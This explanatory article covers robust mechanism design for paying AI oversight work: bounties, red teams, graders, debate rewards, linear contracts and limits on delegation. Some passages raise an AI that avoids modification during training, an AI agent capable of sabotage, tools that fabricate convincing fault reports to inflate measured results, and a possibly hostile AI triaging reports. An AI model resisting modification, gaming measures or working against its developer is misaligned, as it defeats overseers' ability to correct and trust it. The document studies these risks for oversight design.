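# Designing payments for AI oversight that hold up when costs and participants are unknown

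## What oversight payments are and what it means for them to be robust

Developers of AI systems pay people to look for faults in those systems, grade their outputs and audit them, and they train other AI systems to do part of the same work. An oversight scheme is a rule that pays or rewards people or AI systems for finding faults in, judging or checking an AI system. The party that sets the rule is the principal, and those who respond to it are agents. Economists use the term mechanism for any rule that, like this one, turns reports, actions or outcomes into payments and decisions. Robust mechanism design studies mechanisms for a principal who does not know every detail of the setting. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, surveys the field and distinguishes it from older theory by one feature: the principal cannot put a probability on everything unknown.

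### Four kinds of scheme

An invented example of each kind shows who plays which part.

- A bounty is a standing offer to anyone. A developer promises $1,000 to the first person who reports a way to make its chatbot reveal another user's messages. The developer is the principal, and whoever goes looking is an agent.
- A red team attacks a system on purpose to expose its weaknesses. A developer hires eight security specialists for the two weeks before a release and pays each a daily fee plus $500 for every confirmed failure. The specialists are the agents.
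- Evaluator pay goes to annotators, who label or compare a model's outputs, and to graders, who score them. A data company pays an annotator 40 cents to read two answers to a medical question and mark the better one. The company is the principal here, although it is also an agent of the developer that ordered the labels.
- In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The developer gives the winner a reward of +1 and the loser −1. The models are the agents.

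The debaters' +1 is a training reward, not money. A training procedure uses this number to adjust a model so that behaviour that earns a high number becomes more likely. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example that does involve money, in which a brand uses an AI agent to write marketing content and could pay for it by the token, by subscription or by results. That payment goes to a company, and it changes the model only if the company builds the same incentive into training.

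Rewarding a model in training also changes its dispositions, whereas a reviewer who earns $10 keeps much the same preferences as before. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, which points out that a model that knows it is in training may want to avoid modification. Theorems about agents who maximise their pay therefore apply to trained models only to the extent that training produces a system that acts as if it valued the reward.

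### A bonus that works at $10 and fails at $12

Suppose a developer wants a reviewer to check the log of an AI system's work for faults. Careful reading costs the reviewer $10 in time and attention, skimming costs nothing, and a careful check is worth $30 to the developer. If the developer can see how the reviewer reads, the best rule is to pay $10.50 for careful reading and nothing otherwise. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the general rule for known costs, which is to reimburse the cost of the planned action, pay nothing for any other action, and add an arbitrarily small bonus so that the agent strictly prefers the planned action.

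If the true cost is $12, careful reading leaves the reviewer $1.50 out of pocket, so the reviewer does not do it. The developer, who expected to come out $19.50 ahead, gets nothing because one estimate was off by $2. Asking the reviewer for the true cost does not solve the problem. The cost is private, meaning that only the reviewer knows it, and a reviewer whose cost is $10 gains by claiming $12.

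In most oversight work the developer cannot see the effort either. It sees only a result, such as a fault that someone else later confirms. Say that careful reading turns up a confirmed fault half the time and skimming one time in ten, and that the developer pays a bonus *b* for each confirmed fault. The payment then has to meet two conditions. The participation condition requires that the reviewer do at least as well by taking the job as by turning it down. The incentive condition requires that careful reading beat skimming:

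0.5*b* − 10 ≥ 0.1*b*, which gives *b* ≥ 25.

In general, the bonus must be at least the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of payment. At *b* = $26, a careful reviewer expects $3 after costs and a skimmer expects $2.60, so careful reading pays more. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when honest, careful behaviour is each participant's best choice, as it is here when the cost of effort is $10. If that cost is $12, the careful reviewer expects only $1, while the skimmer still expects $2.60. The job is still worth taking, so the reviewer keeps it but skims. This failure is harder to notice than a refusal because the developer still receives reviews.

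In theory, a fine for missed faults would restore the incentive, but many schemes rule out fines through limited liability, which means payments to the agent cannot fall below zero.

More elaborate contracts have the same problem, and some have it worse. Carroll describes the classic theory of hidden effort, in which the best contract pays most for the results that most strongly indicate the intended effort. To write such a contract, the principal needs to know the exact probability of every result under every level of effort. Dütting and colleagues call optimal contracts opaque and sensitive to small perturbations, and their running example shows this sensitivity. An agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a high effort at a cost of 2. The optimal contract pays 3 for the best outcome and zero for the others, and it earns the principal 3.5. Under that contract,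 the agent nets 0.5 from either level of effort, and the model assumes the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. If the cost of high effort rises from 2 to 2.01, the agent switches to moderate effort, and the principal's payoff falls to 2.5.

### What can change between design and use

The deployment environment of a payment scheme is the number of participants and their costs, skills, beliefs and options when the scheme is used. In the 1987 chapter *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, the economist Robert Wilson listed the number of participants and their endowments, preferences and information as things that can change while the trading rules stay fixed. A designer of oversight payments has to consider six such things.

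- Costs: at $12 instead of $10, the reviewer's bonus has to rise from $25 to $30.
- Skills: if a careful reviewer finds a fault only 35% of the time, the threshold is $40.
- Numbers: a $1,000 bounty for the first report of a fault that someone is sure to find is worth $500 to each of two equally quick searchers and $20 to each of fifty.
- Beliefs: where two annotators earn a bonus for agreeing, careful reading may pay only for one who expects the other to read carefully as well.
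- Available actions: a free tool that finds easy faults could lift a skimmer's success rate from 10% to 30%, and the threshold then doubles to $50. The same tool might also write convincing reports of faults that do not exist.
- The quality of the signal: triage is the work of deciding whether a submitted report is valid. If triage staff wrongly reject one valid report in five, the threshold goes up to $31.25, although nothing about the reviewer has changed.

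Several of these can move together. A better AI tool alters costs, skills and options at once, and it may draw in new participants.

### Wilson's criticism

The concern that mechanisms depend on information nobody has is as old as the theory. Its best-known statement is a passage in Wilson's 1987 chapter, which Bergemann and Morris (2012) take as their starting point in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. Wilson accepted that the rules of a trading process may be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. He objected to assuming the same of one participant's probability estimates about another's preferences, and he expected game theory to progress through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge".

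An auction in Carroll's survey shows what goes wrong otherwise. Two buyers each privately know what an object is worth to them, somewhere between 0 and 1. Their values are identical with probability one half and independent otherwise. The seller asks both for their values and sells to the higher bidder at the price that bidder named. Each buyer must also accept a side bet that pays her 1 if the two reports match and costs her 1 if they differ. An honest buyer breaks even on the bet on average. A buyer who understates her value has no chance of a match, so she loses 1 for certain, which is more than a lower price could save her. Both buyers therefore tell the truth, and the seller takes the entire value of the object.

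All of this depends on buyers putting the chance of identical values at one half. If they put it at 40%, they expect to lose 0.20 on the bet, have no profit on the object to offset that loss, and stay away. Carroll points out that the economists behind this result meant it as a comment on the models that permit it, not as practical advice. But a bonus for agreement between annotators is also a bet on matching reports, and it similarly depends on what the annotators expect of one another.

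Later writers turned Wilson's remark into a demand that mechanisms be detail-free, meaning that their rules do not depend on the designer's estimates of costs, beliefs or distributions. Wilson told Carroll that he agreed with the idea in spirit but was surprised to get the credit. Carroll also warns against confusing detail-free or simple mechanisms with robust ones. Lawyers often make a contract robust by listing every contingency they can imagine, which makes it complicated. The $10.50 bonus is very simple, but it fails if an estimate behind it is wrong.

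### Incentives that hold whatever participants believe

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris gave Wilson's criticism a mathematical form. They argued that the literature "assumes too much common knowledge" among the participants and the planner, and proposed making the hidden assumptions explicit and then weakening them. A standard model describes each participant by a payoff type, such as a cost or a piece of evidence, and derives beliefs about the others from one shared probability distribution. Bergemann and Morris instead allowed participants with the same payoff type to hold any beliefs about the others, about the others' beliefs, and so on. They then asked which decision rules still induce honest reports.

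The answer is a condition called ex post incentive compatibility. Let θ be the list of everyone's true types, *f*(θ) the outcome the rule picks, and *u*ᵢ participant *i*'s payoff. The condition is

*u*ᵢ(*f*(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*f*(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θ)

for every participant, every θ and every false report θᵢ′, where θ₋ᵢ stands for the other participants' types. In words, if the others report honestly, no participant would regret an honest report even after learning everything the others knew.

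Suppose a rule picks a single outcome for each list of types. If honesty is to be optimal whatever a participant believes, it must be optimal for a participant who is certain of the others' types. Since that participant could be certain of any types, honesty must be optimal for every list. Conversely, if honesty is optimal for every list, it is optimal under any belief, because the expected payoff under a belief is a weighted average of the payoffs for each list.

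When each participant's payoff depends only on their own information, the condition becomes the older, stricter-sounding requirement of dominant strategies, which means that honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. The theorem justifies this requirement, which designers had often imposed without giving a reason. However, Novikov notes that the equivalence generally fails when several outcomes would be acceptable or when payments must sum to zero.

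Carroll gives an example with several acceptable outcomes, adapted from the 2005 paper. A planner faces two people and will accept either of two plans when the first person is of a certain type. That person gains 2 from plan A and loses 1 from plan B if the second person is of one type, and these payoffs are swapped if the second person is of the other type. No dominant-strategy mechanism always gives the planner an acceptable outcome, but a two-step procedure does. The first person chooses a pair of options based on what they believe about the second, who then picks from the pair. Every choice is acceptable, whatever the first person believes. A designer who considers only dominant-strategy mechanisms would miss this procedure.

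In oversight, one grader's evidence often bears on whether another grader is right, and two further results matter for such cases. Carroll reports a proof that, in a broad class of settings with this interdependence, the only ex post mechanisms are trivial ones. The second result matters because honest reporting can be an equilibrium, meaning no participant gains by changing only their own strategy, while dishonest equilibria also exist. Novikov sets out a 2009 theorem by Bergemann and Morris on when a mechanism also excludes bad outcomes. In its simplest version, each of *n* participants cares about their own information plus γ times the sum of everyone else's. Ex post incentive compatibility requires only that γ be below 1, but excluding bad outcomes requires γ between −1/(*n* − 1) and 1/(*n* − 1). At γ = 0.4, the guarantee against bad outcomes holds for three participants but not for four.

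### Three standards of robustness

Writers who call a mechanism robust may have any of three standards in mind, and a scheme can pass one and fail another.

The dominant-strategy standard requires that each agent have one best course of action whatever the others do, so the designer need not predict anyone's beliefs. This makes the response to a payment predictable but does not ensure that the payment is the right size. For example, a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $10.50 for visibly careful reading meets the standard, because reviewers accept if their cost is lower and decline if it is higher. But if every reviewer's cost is $12, they all decline and the offer buys no careful reading.

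Under the prior-independent standard, a term from computer science, the designer does not know how costs vary in the population and wants a rule that comes close to what a fully informed designer could achieve for a wide range of distributions. Carroll describes a method for sales that also applies to wages. The developer asks a sample of reviewers for their costs and uses the answers to set everyone else's bonus, so reviewers cannot raise their own pay through their answers. The method needs a good number of reviewers from the same population, so it does little for a developer hiring one specialist.

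The worst-case standard ranks mechanisms by their worst-case guarantee, which is the least the principal can get in any environment considered possible. If the developer considers any cost from $8 to $15 possible and can see effort, a bonus of $15.50 guarantees a gain of $14.50 on the $30 check, while a bonus of $10.50 guarantees zero. With the larger bonus, the developer overpays if the cost turns out to be $8. The guarantee also depends on which environments the developer considers possible. If a cost of $40 is possible, no bonus guarantees any gain. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, applied this standard to an agent with unknown options and found that the best contract pays a fixed share of the result.

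Critics say that real decision-makers rarely plan for the extreme worst case. Carroll replies that they rarely hold a complete set of probabilities either, so worst-case and probability-based models are both simplifications. He credits Tilman Börgers with a more practical objection, that a mechanism can have the best possible guarantee even though another mechanism never does worse and does better in some environments outside the worst case. Some economists prefer to minimise regret, the gap between what the principal gets and what the principal could have got with full knowledge.

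A designer with a decent estimate may not want a guarantee that covers every possible case. Carroll gives the example of a seller who thinks a buyer's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The seller sets a price of 2 and expects a profit of 4/3. If the middle value is actually slightly below 2, that buyer won't buy, and expected profit halves to 2/3. Giving a small part of the profit back to the buyer limits the loss. For an error of size ε, a rebate on the order of √ε keeps the loss to the order of √ε as well. Carroll and a co-author proved a similar result for hidden effort. For the same reason, the designer should not set a reviewer's bonus at the bare minimum implied by the estimate.

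### How the question reached AI safety

Robust mechanism design entered AI safety largely as a question about AI agents. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* on a forum for alignment researchers, in a series on topics it wanted to fund. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. The agenda treats alignment as a game between a human principal and an AI agent, and starts from the concern that more capable models may have abilities nobody anticipated. UK AISI asks how well proposed safety mechanisms would hold up against actions the designer never listed, and whether Bergemann and Morris's 2005 work could help relax the assumptions behind those mechanisms.

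UK AISI also points out in its agenda that Carroll's result on paying a fixed share depends on the agent having no action, such as corporate sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. UK AISI does not want to assume this of an AI agent, and it asks which mechanism is best when lowering the probability of harm also makes the model less useful. It also asks which of an AI agent's actions a principal can write into a contract.

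Funding followed in July 2025, when the institute's Alignment Project began with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and the total rose to £27 million. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that Canada's contribution included four projects that draw on game theory, statistics and physics, each receiving $165,000 for a year. Applications have since closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

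Bergemann and Morris are among the grantees. In their project, they model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and study "memory design", the choice of what an AI system remembers or deliberately forgets. UK AISI expects the work to help in designing institutions and rules around deployed AI systems. As the institute describes it, the project does not deal with what to pay a person who finds a fault or grades an answer.

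## Choosing the form of payment when the agent's options are unknown

A developer that hires a reviewer usually knows only some of the ways the reviewer could do the work. The reviewer may have a faster method, a tool that does half the reading, or a shortcut the developer hasn't thought of. Carroll's 2015 theorem shows that, in this case, no way of tying pay to results has a higher worst-case guarantee than the best linear contract, which pays the reviewer a fixed share of the measured result.

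In Carroll's model, the agent chooses an action that the principal cannot see. Each action has a cost to the agent and determines the probabilities of results worth different amounts of money. The principal knows of at least one action whose expected result is worth more than its cost, and allows for any number of others without assigning them probabilities. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected amounts of money. Limited liability holds, and neither the value of a result nor the cost of an action can be negative. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected pay after costs and breaks ties in the principal's favour.

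### What a fixed share guarantees

Suppose the developer knows that a careful review costs the reviewer $25 and produces results worth $100 on average. The developer offers the reviewer half of whatever the results are worth.

1. A careful review leaves the reviewer $50 − $25 = $25.
2. The reviewer will choose some other method only if it also leaves at least $25 after costs. Since costs are never negative, the payment itself must then average at least $25.
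3. The payment is half the result, so the result must average at least $50.
4. The developer keeps the other half, which is at least $25.

These steps hold whatever the other method is. The floor is also exact, because a free method that produces slightly more than $50 would attract the reviewer and leave the developer with only slightly more than $25.

For a share α and a known action with expected result E[*y*] and cost *c*, the same steps give a guarantee of

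((1 − α)/α) × (αE[*y*] − *c*) = E[*y*] + *c* − αE[*y*] − *c*/α.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives *c*/α² = E[*y*], so the best share is √(*c*/E[*y*]) and the guarantee is (√E[*y*] − √*c*)². If E[*y*] is $100 and *c* is $25, the best share is one half and the guarantee is $25.

| Share | Reviewer's net from careful review | Lowest average result the reviewer might choose | Developer's guarantee |
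|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | $15 | $37.50 | $22.50 |
| 50% | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 60% | $35 | $58.33 | $23.33 |
| 80% | $55 | $68.75 | $13.75 |

A developer certain that careful review was the only productive option would pay the reviewer a 25% share and keep $75, but that share guarantees nothing if other options exist. Economists often assume full knowledge of the agent's options and then consider only linear contracts for convenience. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice, because the best share under full knowledge is generally different. The guarantee is also only a minimum. If careful review turns out to be the reviewer's best option, the half share earns the developer $50.

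When the developer knows several methods, it should build the contract around the one with the largest √E[*y*] − √*c*, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. A quick method that produces $64 at a cost of $4 creates a surplus of $60, less than the careful review's $75. But a contract built around the quick method guarantees the developer $36 while giving the agent a share of only 25%.

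### How a threshold bonus fails

Many employers instead pay a bonus for reaching a target. Suppose the developer pays $50 for any result worth at least $50, and a careful review always delivers exactly $100. The reviewer nets $25 from careful work, just as under the half share. But if the reviewer finds a free way to deliver exactly $50, they net the full $50 bonus by using it, and the developer keeps nothing. With this target, the best bonus for the developer is about $35, which raises the guarantee to only $4.29.

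Carroll's method for finding the guarantee of any contract shows how general the problem is. If the known work reaches a target *T* with probability *p* and the bonus is *B*, the reviewer nets *pB* − *c*. A free method that reaches the target with probability *p* − *c*/*B*, and otherwise produces nothing, gives the reviewer the same net pay and leaves the developer (*p* − *c*/*B*)(*T* − *B*). The developer can raise this to at most (√(*pT*) − √*c*)² by choosing *B*.

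This is the formula for the fixed share with *pT* in place of the expected result. Since *pT* cannot exceed the expected result, no target bonus can guarantee more than the best share. The two guarantees are equal only when the known work delivers either exactly *T* or nothing, so a target of $100 does as well as the best share for a review that always delivers $100. If the review delivers $50 or $150 with equal chance, the best target is $150, which guarantees about $13.40, compared with $25 for the best share.

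Some tasks can only succeed or fail. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2021) observe in *Combinatorial Contracts* that, for these tasks, paying a share of the value is the same as paying a bonus for success, and that this contract is optimal even for a principal who knows everything. If every confirmed fault is worth the same and a review finds at most one, the developer only has to choose the size of the bonus.

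### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll's proof starts from any contract *w*, which pays *w*(*y*) for a result *y*, and finds a straight line that does at least as well. Let *V* be what the agent nets from the best known action under *w*. The worst hidden option is a free one whose mix of results pays the agent *V* on average and leaves the principal as little as possible. Carroll shows that there are numbers κ and λ, with λ above zero, such that

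*y* − *w*(*y*) ≥ κ + λ*w*(*y*) for every possible result,

and such that the guarantee of *w* is exactly κ + λ*V*. In other words, whatever *w* guarantees comes from a linear relation between what the principal keeps and what the agent gets.

Replacing *w* with the contract *w*′(*y*) = (*y* − κ)/(1 + λ) turns the inequality into an equality. The new contract pays at least as much as *w* for every result, so the agent still nets at least *V* from known work and will not accept an average payment below *V*. The principal therefore keeps at least κ + λ*V*, as before. The new contract may contain a fixed fee, but removing the fee changes none of the agent's choices, saves the principal money, and leaves a contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the result.

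Replacing the $35 bonus for reaching $50 with a 70% share of the result raises the guarantee from $4.29 to $19.29. The 70% comes from drawing a line through a payment of zero for a result of zero and a payment of $35 for a result of $50. The best share is lower than 70%.

### Which assumptions the guarantee needs

The guarantee drops from $75 to $25 entirely because of limited liability. Without it, the developer could charge the reviewer $75 in advance and hand over the whole result. The reviewer would break even on a careful review, and the developer would have its $75 whatever method the reviewer used.

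The assumption that no action costs less than zero is easier to overlook. An agent may gain from doing a job badly, for instance when a contractor pays the reviewer $10 to leave a fault out of the report. Carroll allows for such gains if they are limited, which has the same effect as adding the largest possible gain to every cost. With a possible gain of $10, the $25 review counts as costing $35, and the guarantee falls to about $16.70. If the gain could reach $75, no contract would guarantee anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable where an agent could profit greatly from undesirable actions. The model also doesn't cover damage without a known limit.

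Carroll shows that a linear contract remains optimal even if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. The result therefore doesn't depend on a worst case in which the agent produces valuable work for free, which a critic might find far-fetched. The theorem also holds if the agent has only one hidden option, provided that option could be anything. But if the principal knows that any hidden options are slight variations on known ones, the principal cannot rely on the result, and another contract may do better. Offering a menu of contracts, so that agents with different options pick different terms, does not raise the guarantee.

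### When the options are known but the noise is not

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) considers a principal who knows every action, its cost and its average result, but not how results vary around that average. Here too, a linear contract has the best guarantee. If the result averages $100, a linear contract that gives the agent half pays $50 on average however the result varies, whereas the average payment from a bonus depends on the variation.

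Suppose the reviewer can either read carefully, as before, or skim for free and produce $20 on average. If skimming always produced $20, a $25 bonus for a result of $100 would be enough. But skimming might produce $100 one time in five and nothing otherwise. The skimmer would then expect $5 from the bonus, while the careful reader would net nothing. Paying the reviewer 31.25% of the result makes careful reading at least as attractive as skimming, whatever the pattern of results, and leaves the developer $68.75. If the reviewer may also have methods that the developer has not listed, the best guarantee under Carroll's formula is $25. A complete list of the reviewer's options therefore raises the guarantee by $43.75 per review, but the developer should be slow to assume that its list is complete.

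Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extends the result to an agent who divides effort among several tasks. Zuo also separates the signal that determines pay from the benefit to the principal. This is closer to oversight, where a developer pays for reports and benefits from safer systems. The principal knows the average signal that each level of effort produces but not the noise around it, and gets the best guarantee by paying a fixed rate on each task's signal.

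For teams, Zuo assumes that the project produces nothing unless every member works. Under that assumption, if any member is paid something other than a fixed fee plus a fixed share, the only equilibrium that holds under every possible form of noise is one in which nobody makes any effort. This is an argument against a team bonus for hitting a target, at least where the members are as unsure about the noise as the developer is.

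### Drawing the share at random

Worst-case reasoning can lead to a contract with almost no incentive. The reviewer in the earlier example finds a fault half the time by reading carefully, at a cost of $10, and one time in ten by skimming for free. If each fault is worth $60, careful reading produces $30 on average and skimming produces $6. A bonus designed around careful reading would be about $35 per fault and would guarantee the payer $5.36. Paying a token amount and accepting the skimming guarantees the payer almost $6, so it is the better choice under the theorem.

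Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) show in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* that the principal can often do better by drawing the share at random and announcing it before the agent starts work. Every contract in the lottery should still be linear. If *U*(α) is what the agent nets from the best known action at share α, the best guarantee is the highest value of

*U*(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

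Let α* be the share at which this peaks. The lottery draws a share of at most α with probability ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*). For the reviewer who might skim, the shares range from zero to about 70%, and the guarantee rises from $6 to about $9.10. For the $100 review, the shares range from zero to about 62%, and the guarantee rises from $25 to about $38.20.

The lottery helps because a hidden option that is bad for the developer at one share is less bad at another. Under the fixed half share, the worst option is a free method that yields just over $50. If the developer had drawn a 30% share for the agent, it would have kept about $35 of that.

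The lottery improves the guarantee but earns less in ordinary conditions. If careful review is the only productive option, the fixed half share earns $50, while the lottery earns $38.20 on average because about 30% of the time it draws a share too low to make careful work worthwhile. The relative gain in the guarantee has no upper limit, but it is largest when the guarantee is small. For a review that costs $90 and produces $100, the lottery raises the guarantee from $0.26 to about $2.

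Peng and Tang (2024) point out in *Optimal Robust Contract Design* that randomising achieves nothing if the agent's hidden options can depend on the outcome of the draw. Their model covers a reviewer who already owns a tool, but not one who draws a 60% share and then looks for a tool. Since reviewers often can look for new methods after seeing the terms, a developer should not count on the larger guarantee from randomising.

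### What a fixed share gives up

A contract tuned to correct estimates earns the principal more than a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share. In the example with three levels of effort, the survey by Dütting and colleagues finds that the optimal contract earns the principal 3.5 and the best linear contract earns 3. Small errors can also hurt a linear contract. A share of exactly one half induces high effort when that effort costs 2, but if it costs 2.01, the agent drops to moderate effort and the principal gets 2. A share of 51% would have earned the principal 2.94. The survey describes raising the share as a safe direction because a principal who sets it slightly too high loses only slightly. This also helps a principal who adjusts the share over time.

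Part of the loss comes from paying the agent a share of results it would have produced anyway. In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, an agent can produce a result of 1 for free or a result of 3 at a cost of 4/3. A principal who pays 4/3 for a result of 3, and nothing for a result of 1, keeps 5/3. A linear contract has to give the agent two-thirds of the result to get the same effort, which leaves the principal only 1.

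Dütting and colleagues prove that with *n* actions, the optimal contract earns at most *n* times as much as the best linear one. They also show that the worst possible ratio between the two contracts' earnings grows only with the logarithm of the spread in the actions' average results, or of the spread in their costs. Linear contracts therefore do very badly only when the agent has many options that differ enormously in both average results and costs. Oversight may sometimes fit that description, since finding a fault that exposes every user's messages can be worth thousands of times more than finding a cosmetic one.

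However, the optimal contract's advantage is partly theoretical. In another of the paper's examples, with six possible results between 1 and 5.2, the optimal contract pays 3.93 for a result of 5, 2.04 for 5.1, and nothing for 5.2. An agent who achieved 5.2 would earn more by hiding part of the result. A security tester can easily leave part of a finding out of a report, so a developer could not expect to get the full benefit of such a contract.

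### What to share when nobody can price a fault

All of this assumes that the result has a money value both sides can observe. A salesperson's revenue mostly meets this condition. But the value of finding a fault is the harm the fault would have caused, which nobody will see once the developer has fixed it.

The nearest substitute is a price list based on severity. Kambhampati and colleagues note that their result extends to outcomes with several attributes, as long as the principal has a function that converts the attributes into value and the agent gets a share of that value. A price list works this way if its payments are proportional to the developer's estimate of what each class of fault is worth. A flat fee per confirmed fault can reward testers more for finding less valuable faults. Suppose a tester has time to find either one serious fault worth $1,000 or five minor ones worth $10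 each. At a flat $50 per fault, the tester earns $50 for the serious fault or $250 for the minor ones. If the tester chooses the minor ones, the developer pays $250 for $50 of value. At a 5% share, the tester still earns $50 for the serious fault, but only $2.50 for the five minor ones together.

If both parties are risk-neutral, random errors in the price list don't weaken the guarantee, as long as the scores are right on average for every action the agent might take. The payment formula can also include other measurements, such as how much code a reviewer has covered. Carroll proves that when such measurements carry information about the agent's minimum costs, an optimal contract adds a fixed rate for each one. But his proof requires the principal to measure the true result too, so the other measurements can supplement it but not replace it.

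The guarantee fails when the agent can raise the measured result without raising the real one. Suppose an AI tool writes convincing reports that are measured as worth $200 but are worth nothing. Under the half share, a reviewer who uses it nets $100, compared with $25 for careful work, and the developer loses $100. The four-step argument still guarantees a minimum measured result, but no longer a minimum real result. Zuo's theorem does not help either, because it assumes that the principal knows how every available action affects the average signal.

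A partial guarantee survives if the developer can be sure that at least some fraction β of any measured result is real. For a careful review whose measured and real results are both $100 on average, the argument then gives a guarantee of

(√(βE[*y*]) − √*c*)²

at a share of √(β*c*/E[*y*]). If β is 0.8, the guarantee is about $15.60. If β is 0.5, it falls to about $4.30, and at 0.25 or below it is zero. Better checking of reports that raised β from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore add about $11 to the guarantee on each review, which gives the developer a figure to compare with the cost of the checking. It should not simply take β from old reports, though. The survey by Dütting and colleagues observes, in discussing exams and credit scores, that people change their behaviour in response to being measured, and reports that earned nothing may say little about reports that earn $50.

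When the agent is an AI system in training, a developer loses nothing by giving a higher reward, so it can set the reward equal to the entire measured result. If the system acts as if it valued the reward, and careful review carries a training penalty equivalent to $25, then any method it chooses must produce a measured result of at least $75. If the measure is accurate, the developer keeps all $75, three times the guarantee it gets from a paid reviewer. With β at 0.5, the guarantee is $37.50, and the developer can raise it only by improving the measure.

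## Limiting the agent when some options are ruinous or hidden

A fixed share protects the developer only if no result can be worse than worthless. Suppose the reviewer who earns half the result, and nets $25 from a careful $100 review, finds a free method that the developer never listed. Instead of reading the logs, the reviewer runs a script against the live system. Ninety-nine times in a hundred the script produces results worth $120, and once in a hundred it does $10,000 of damage. Under limited liability the reviewer receives either $60 or nothing:

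- The reviewer expects 0.99 × 60 = $59.40, so the script beats careful work.
- The developer expects 0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −$40.60.

Changing the reviewer's share does not help, because the script earns the reviewer that share of $118.80 on average at no cost, while careful work earns the same share of $100 and costs $25.

The argument for the guarantee relied on the payment being half the result, which isn't true when the result is negative, because the payment stops at zero. Carroll avoids the problem by counting the lowest possible result as zero. His theorem still applies if the developer measures results from −$10,000, so that a careful review counts as $10,100. The best contract then pays the reviewer about 5% of this, or $502 for a review worth $100, because the reviewer needs to have a substantial amount to lose. Even this contract guarantees only that the developer loses no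 more than about $880 on average, which is worse than hiring nobody.

### Making the agent bear the loss

If the reviewer had to pay half the damage, the script would earn them only $9.40 on average, and they would read the logs. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, drop limited liability and find that the best contract again gives the agent a constant share, this time in exchange for a fixed fee. But a reviewer would need $5,000 to cover half the damage.

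A developer might instead hold back pay and cancel it if something goes wrong. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, studied this idea in finance, where a manager can earn steady returns by taking a small risk of a huge loss. They found that managers can still game contracts with postponed bonuses and clawbacks unless investors can see the managers' positions and strategies.

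For example, suppose the developer withholds all pay until the reviewer has finished fifty reviews, and cancels it after any disaster. A careful reviewer nets $1,250. One who runs the script every time has a 60.5% chance of avoiding disaster and collecting $3,000, an average of about $1,815. A longer delay would deter this gamble, but not one that causes a disaster once in 100,000 reviews.

A developer training an AI system can set a reward of −5,000 as easily as +60, but the penalty affects the system only if the damage occurs during training and the developer notices it. A disaster with a 1% chance of occurring in each training run has a 37% chance of never occurring in a hundred runs.

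### Limits in place of payments

The other remedy is to restrict what the agent may do. If the developer gives the reviewer read-only access to the logs, and nothing the reviewer can do with that access causes damage, the lowest result is zero again and the fixed share regains its guarantee. But access that can do damage is often useful too, so restricting it can make the review less valuable. If read-only access reduces the value of a careful review from $100 to $81, the best guarantee falls from $25 to (√81 − √25)² = $16. The developer should also list what it permits rather than what it forbids, since a list of forbidden methods would have left out the script.

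Giving an agent narrow permission can make sense even when its motives are poor. Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, find that trusting an agent with whatever problem arises requires almost perfect agreement on values, but that trusting it in one context can be worthwhile despite significant disagreement, because the agent may be more accurate or more capable.

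Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, finds that when an agent makes many decisions and the principal does not know the agent's preferences, limits such as rankings, budgets and quotas can give the principal the best worst-case guarantee. For example, suppose a developer does not know whether a grader is harsh or lenient. If the grader must mark exactly 20 of 100 reports as serious, either type will pick the 20 with the worst faults.

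In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) assume that the principal knows the agent's favourite action in every situation but not what the agent will choose when a rule forbids it. The best set of permitted actions has no gaps, because the principal cannot predict which side of a gap an agent would choose if its favourite action fell inside. In one of their examples, the agent wants to move all the way to a target and the principal wants to move only part of the way. The principal would set an intermediate limit if it knew the agent's second choices. Without that knowledge, it should forbid any movement if its ideal is less than halfway to the target, and permit everything if its ideal is more than halfway. Adding payments does not improve the payoff the principal can guarantee, because in the worst case the agent cares only about the money.

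### An AI that may be working against the developer

A quota cannot help if the grader's goal is to pick the wrong reports. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies this problem for an AI whose objective is either the same as the designer's or the opposite. The paper's example is medical treatment, but the model also fits triage. Suppose a developer receives 900 fault reports and knows from experience that 400 of them are real. Acting on a real report is worth +1, acting on a false one is worth −1, and ignoring a report is worth 0. Without the AI, the developer's best choice is to ignore them all.

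The developer can fix the number of reports the AI must select, which is easy to audit. It can also restrict the information the AI sees, so that nothing in it moves the probability that a report is real below one bound or above another. Because the developer does not know how the information relates to the truth, it considers a best case, in which the information is as useful as the bounds allow and the AI is aligned, and a worst case, in which the AI is hostile and the information suits its purposes. The developer puts a weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best. The frontier is the set of best-case and worst-case pairs that no other design beats in both cases.

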